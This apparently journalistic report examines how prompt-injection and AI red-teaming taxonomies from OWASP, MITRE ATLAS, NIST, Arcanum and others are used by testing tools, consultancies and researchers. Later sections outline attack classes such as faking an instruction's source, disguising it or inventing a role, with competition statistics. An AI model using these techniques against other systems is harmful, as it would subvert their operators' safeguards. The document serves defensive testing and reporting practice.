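Promptfoo's *MITRE ATLAS* describes the tool's ready-made test sets for ATLAS. Fifteen of the 16 ATLAS tactics have at least one matching check, and Promptfoo marks the other, AI Model Access, as a gap. The tool also has test sets for OWASP and for NIST's risk management framework.

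However, the matches can be loose. In ATLAS, Resource Development is the stage where an attacker acquires tools and infrastructure. Promptfoo tests for it by checking whether the model will help with cybercrime, illegal drugs or weapons. The retailer's assistant could pass by refusing to discuss drugs, and a summary might then list Resource Development as covered. A buyer should ask which tests ran under each heading.

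Microsoft and Tencent also use OWASP's newer list for agents in their tools. Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Top 10* is a machine-readable version of the list for AI agents to consult when they assess other agents. It is dated February 2026, about two months after OWASP released the list. Tencent's *OWASP ASI Classification Framework* gives the company's AI-Infra-Guard scanner the same ten categories for sorting its findings.

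The clearest outside use of Arcanum's taxonomy is the prompt injection test in OWASP's Secure Agent Playbook. The playbook works as a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and has 15 skills, or sets of instructions. According to OWASP, a user can ask the agent to test a chatbot for prompt injection and the agent will load the relevant skill, so someone could run a test based on Haddix's work without knowing it. Few people seem to have done so early on. In April 2026, when the repository was eleven days old, it had six stars and three forks (copies that other users make to modify), but these counts are very little evidence of its use since.

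Arcanum's own codes have seen less adoption. Executive Offense promoted them for client reports and scanners, but no well-known report or tool outside Arcanum's own material uses them. Even OWASP's playbook numbers its intents differently.

The lack of public references to Arcanum's codes is weak evidence that nobody uses them. The codes are only about five months old, and clients rarely publish their test reports. A tester may also use the taxonomy to think of attacks but describe the findings in OWASP's terms, so the report wouldn't mention Arcanum. Without public references, though, a tester can't assume that a client will recognise the codes.

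### What consultancies name

Hacken's method, which has strict rules on evidence, is a useful case because the whole document is public. Ajayi names both of OWASP's Top 10 lists, MITRE ATLAS, several NIST documents, two ISO standards and the EU AI Act, but doesn't mention Arcanum, even in the long appendix of tools.

In *From Guardrails to Proof*, HackerOne promises customers of its prompt injection testing service a report that refers to the OWASP Top 10, MITRE ATLAS and NIST's risk management framework. The page is an advertisement, so it is better evidence of what HackerOne thinks buyers want than of what its testers do. Like Arcanum, HiddenLayer bases its red team's work on its own taxonomy.

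| Adopter | What it is | Schemes it names |
|---|---|---|
| garak, by NVIDIA | Testing tool | OWASP LLM Top 10, CWE, AVID, EU AI Act |
| Promptfoo | Testing tool | OWASP LLM Top 10, MITRE ATLAS, NIST risk framework |
| AI-Infra-Guard, by Tencent | Scanner | OWASP agentic Top 10 |
| SEC536, by Nethercott and Douglas | Course | OWASP LLM Top 10, MITRE ATLAS |
| Hacken's method, by Ajayi | Consultancy method | Both OWASP lists, MITRE ATLAS, NIST risk framework, ISO standards, EU AI Act |
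| HackerOne | Testing service | OWASP LLM Top 10, MITRE ATLAS, NIST risk framework |
| Secure Agent Playbook, by OWASP | Procedures for AI agents | Both OWASP lists, Arcanum |

All seven name an OWASP list, and only the playbook names Arcanum. But these seven aren't a random sample, and the last one comes from OWASP itself.

In this table, "NIST" for Hacken, HackerOne and Promptfoo refers to NIST's risk management framework, which organises a company's work under the headings Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST's catalogue of attacks is a separate document, so a supplier can truthfully say that its reports follow NIST without using any entry from the catalogue.

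"OWASP" is similarly ambiguous. In the table, it nearly always refers to a ranked list of risks, but Astra's sequence for penetration testers suggests that some practitioners also follow OWASP's AI Testing Guide. Hacken could have adopted OWASP's numbered tests, but it wrote its own procedure and used the Top 10 lists for planning and reporting. Haddix and Bahmad also designed their own procedures.

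This division makes commercial sense. A consultancy competes partly on how it tests, so it has a reason to keep its own method, but it gains nothing from using its own name for prompt injection that clients have to look up. For the retailer, this means two reports with identical OWASP headings may describe very different amounts of work.

### Legal requirements and surveys

A tool or method can mention the EU AI Act without being required by it. Ajayi tells Hacken's staff to work out legal obligations with lawyers, based on the system, the company's role and the location. Hacken's testers may not present a technical test as proof of compliance, and a reference to a framework isn't a certification. If the retailer needs evidence for a regulator, it should agree with its lawyers on what that evidence is before buying a test.

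Private contracts are harder to observe, so a large buyer may require OWASP categories without anyone outside the deal knowing. HackerOne's sales pitch suggests that such demand exists but doesn't show how common it is.

None of this evidence shows what share of AI applications is tested at all. A survey could, though security vendors often sponsor such surveys and have an interest in the answer. For its 2025 *Hacker-Powered Security Report*, HackerOne worked with a company called UserEvidence on a survey of 99 respondents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points for a result of 50%. The people a security vendor can reach are also probably more interested in testing than most. A vendor survey may still be useful for comparing its respondents with each other, such as whether companies with agents test more often than those with simple chatbots.

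### Familiar names and mappings

Clients' familiarity with OWASP helps its labels spread. Many developers already know the foundation from its older Top 10 for web applications, so a tester can cite OWASP in a report without explaining what it is. HackerOne argues that standard labels keep a company's security and governance teams working from the same report. At the retailer, the OWASP label helps a risk manager who needs to know which line of the risk register to update much more than it helps the developers, who need to know which service paid the refund.

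Mappings between schemes make it easier to use more than one. The 2026 Top 10 expanded its references to NIST, MITRE ATLAS, CWE and OWASP's agentic list, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project has added a separate crosswalk to established security and compliance frameworks. Arcanum's "Also Known As" lists also help by giving alternative names for its entries.

A mapping may bring a small publisher like Haddix more users while making the taxonomy's adoption less visible. Testers can use Arcanum's detailed entries and still write reports in terms the client knows, which removes a reason to avoid the taxonomy. But they no longer need to include the PIT codes, so clients never learn them.

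Ready-made data files help too. Promptfoo's users can select an entire ATLAS test set with one line of configuration, and Microsoft's copy of the agentic list is already in a format AI agents can read. Developers could use Arcanum's data file in the same way, but someone would still have to write and maintain the tests, because a list of names doesn't specify what a scanner should send.

### Forty-four schemes

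Parker and colleagues joked about adding "yet another standard" when they introduced HiddenLayer's taxonomy. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) later compared 44 taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes for prompt injection and jailbreaks, with 1,488 categories in total. Nearly every scheme addressed how attackers construct their text, but no two divided that subject in the same way. The full comparison includes version 1.6.1 of Arcanum's taxonomy, but the main table of 29 schemes does not.

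The datasets researchers use to test defences are also inconsistent. Damianakis and Psounis surveyed more than 20 public datasets of prompt injections and found no standard set of attack categories in any of them. Some record only whether a text is an attack, while others describe each technique in free text. A developer can't easily combine the datasets to find out which kinds of attack a filter misses.

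To show what a common scheme would reveal, the two researchers sorted thousands of attacks into six classes. An attacker can change the instruction itself, fake its source, disguise it, give the model a reason to comply, invent a situation or role, or dictate the form of the reply. Several widely used benchmarks for agent defences, including AgentDojo, covered only two to four of the six classes.

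They then compared these curated collections with LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant and could adjust to its defences:

| Class of attack | Curated collections | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|
| Fake source | 35% | 76% |
| Disguise | 5% | 69% |
| Reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
| Invented situation or role | 14% | 4% |

An attack can belong to several classes, so the columns don't add up to 100%. The contrast suggests that benchmarks underrepresent what people try against a working defence. But it rests on a single competition, whose defences may explain part of the pattern, since attackers have more reason to disguise text when a filter might catch it. A language model assigned the labels, and one of the two researchers checked a sample of 300 and found close agreement. A second human reader might still have classified some attacks differently.

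Only eight of the 29 existing schemes in the main table had a category for faking the source, fewer than for any other class. MITRE ATLAS had one, but OWASP's prompt injection entry and NIST's catalogue didn't. Arcanum's End Sequences and History Fabrication are attacks of this kind, so a tester who relies on the most familiar list for ideas may overlook them. This is a good reason to choose attacks from a detailed catalogue and use the familiar list only for reporting.

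Damianakis and Psounis have created another scheme. They hope researchers will use its six classes to report what their benchmarks cover, and they have released more than 440,000 attack texts to make that easier. They published the scheme only in October, so its adoption is still an open question.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's review

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project under the standards body OASIS, and its contributors include staff from Google, Amazon, IBM and Cisco. CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems*, which its board approved in July 2025, reviews frameworks by NIST, MITRE, OWASP and others from the point of view of the people who have to use them.

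The review finds that the frameworks give defenders useful starting points but leave much of the practical work undone. NIST's framework helps a company identify its risks but is less helpful for addressing them. MITRE ATLAS documents attacks well but lacks the defensive detail of MITRE's work on conventional security. The review rates the OWASP Top 10 most favorably because developers can act on it immediately, although it covers only language models and fits poorly into a large company's risk management.

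CoSAI also criticises the overlapping terms across frameworks. A team that finds "Model Security" in one framework and "ML Attack Staging" in another has to work out how they relate before it can assign someone to fix a problem. The review calls for "framework convergence, not proliferation", with common taxonomies, standard testing methods and shared baselines for acceptable behaviour.

The complaint is plausible, and the wide differences Damianakis and Psounis found support it. But CoSAI gives no figures for how much time teams lose, and some of its criticism is out of date. For example, ATLAS now links techniques to mitigations. The call for convergence has had little visible effect. A Cisco employee helped lead the review, but five months after its approval Cisco published its own new framework.

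Each new publisher can point to something the existing schemes leave out, so this isn't necessarily hypocrisy. But users then have one more set of names to reconcile.

### Five revisions in twelve weeks

Frequent revision also slows adoption. Between 17 June and 9 September 2026, HiddenLayer, Arcanum, OWASP, MITRE and Cisco all released or announced new versions of their schemes. New attacks appear quickly enough to justify many of the changes, but every revision gives tool developers, trainers and consultancies more work.

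Stable codes like Arcanum's and MITRE's limit the disruption from name changes. When MITRE renamed a tactic from "ML Attack Staging" to "AI Attack Staging", Promptfoo continued to accept the old name so that existing tests would still run.

OWASP's codes are much less stable, because the number is the risk's rank. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in 2025 and means Unbounded Consumption in 2026. Garak's label for prompt injection has no year and is still correct because that risk has always ranked first, but the other codes need a date.

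Even OWASP's own playbook mixes risk numbers from different editions of its list. The references in its prompt injection test list Insecure Output Handling as LLM02, its number in an early edition, and Excessive Agency as LLM06, its number in the 2025 edition. A developer who looked up LLM02 and LLM06 in the 2026 edition would find Sensitive Information Disclosure and Unbounded Consumption instead.

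Ajayi requires Hacken's reports to state the edition of every framework they use, and lets testers leave out a mapping that doesn't fit. The retailer can ask any supplier to do the same. If the refund fault moves from LLM06 in last year's report to LLM03 in this year's, the reports may be using different editions to classify the same fault.
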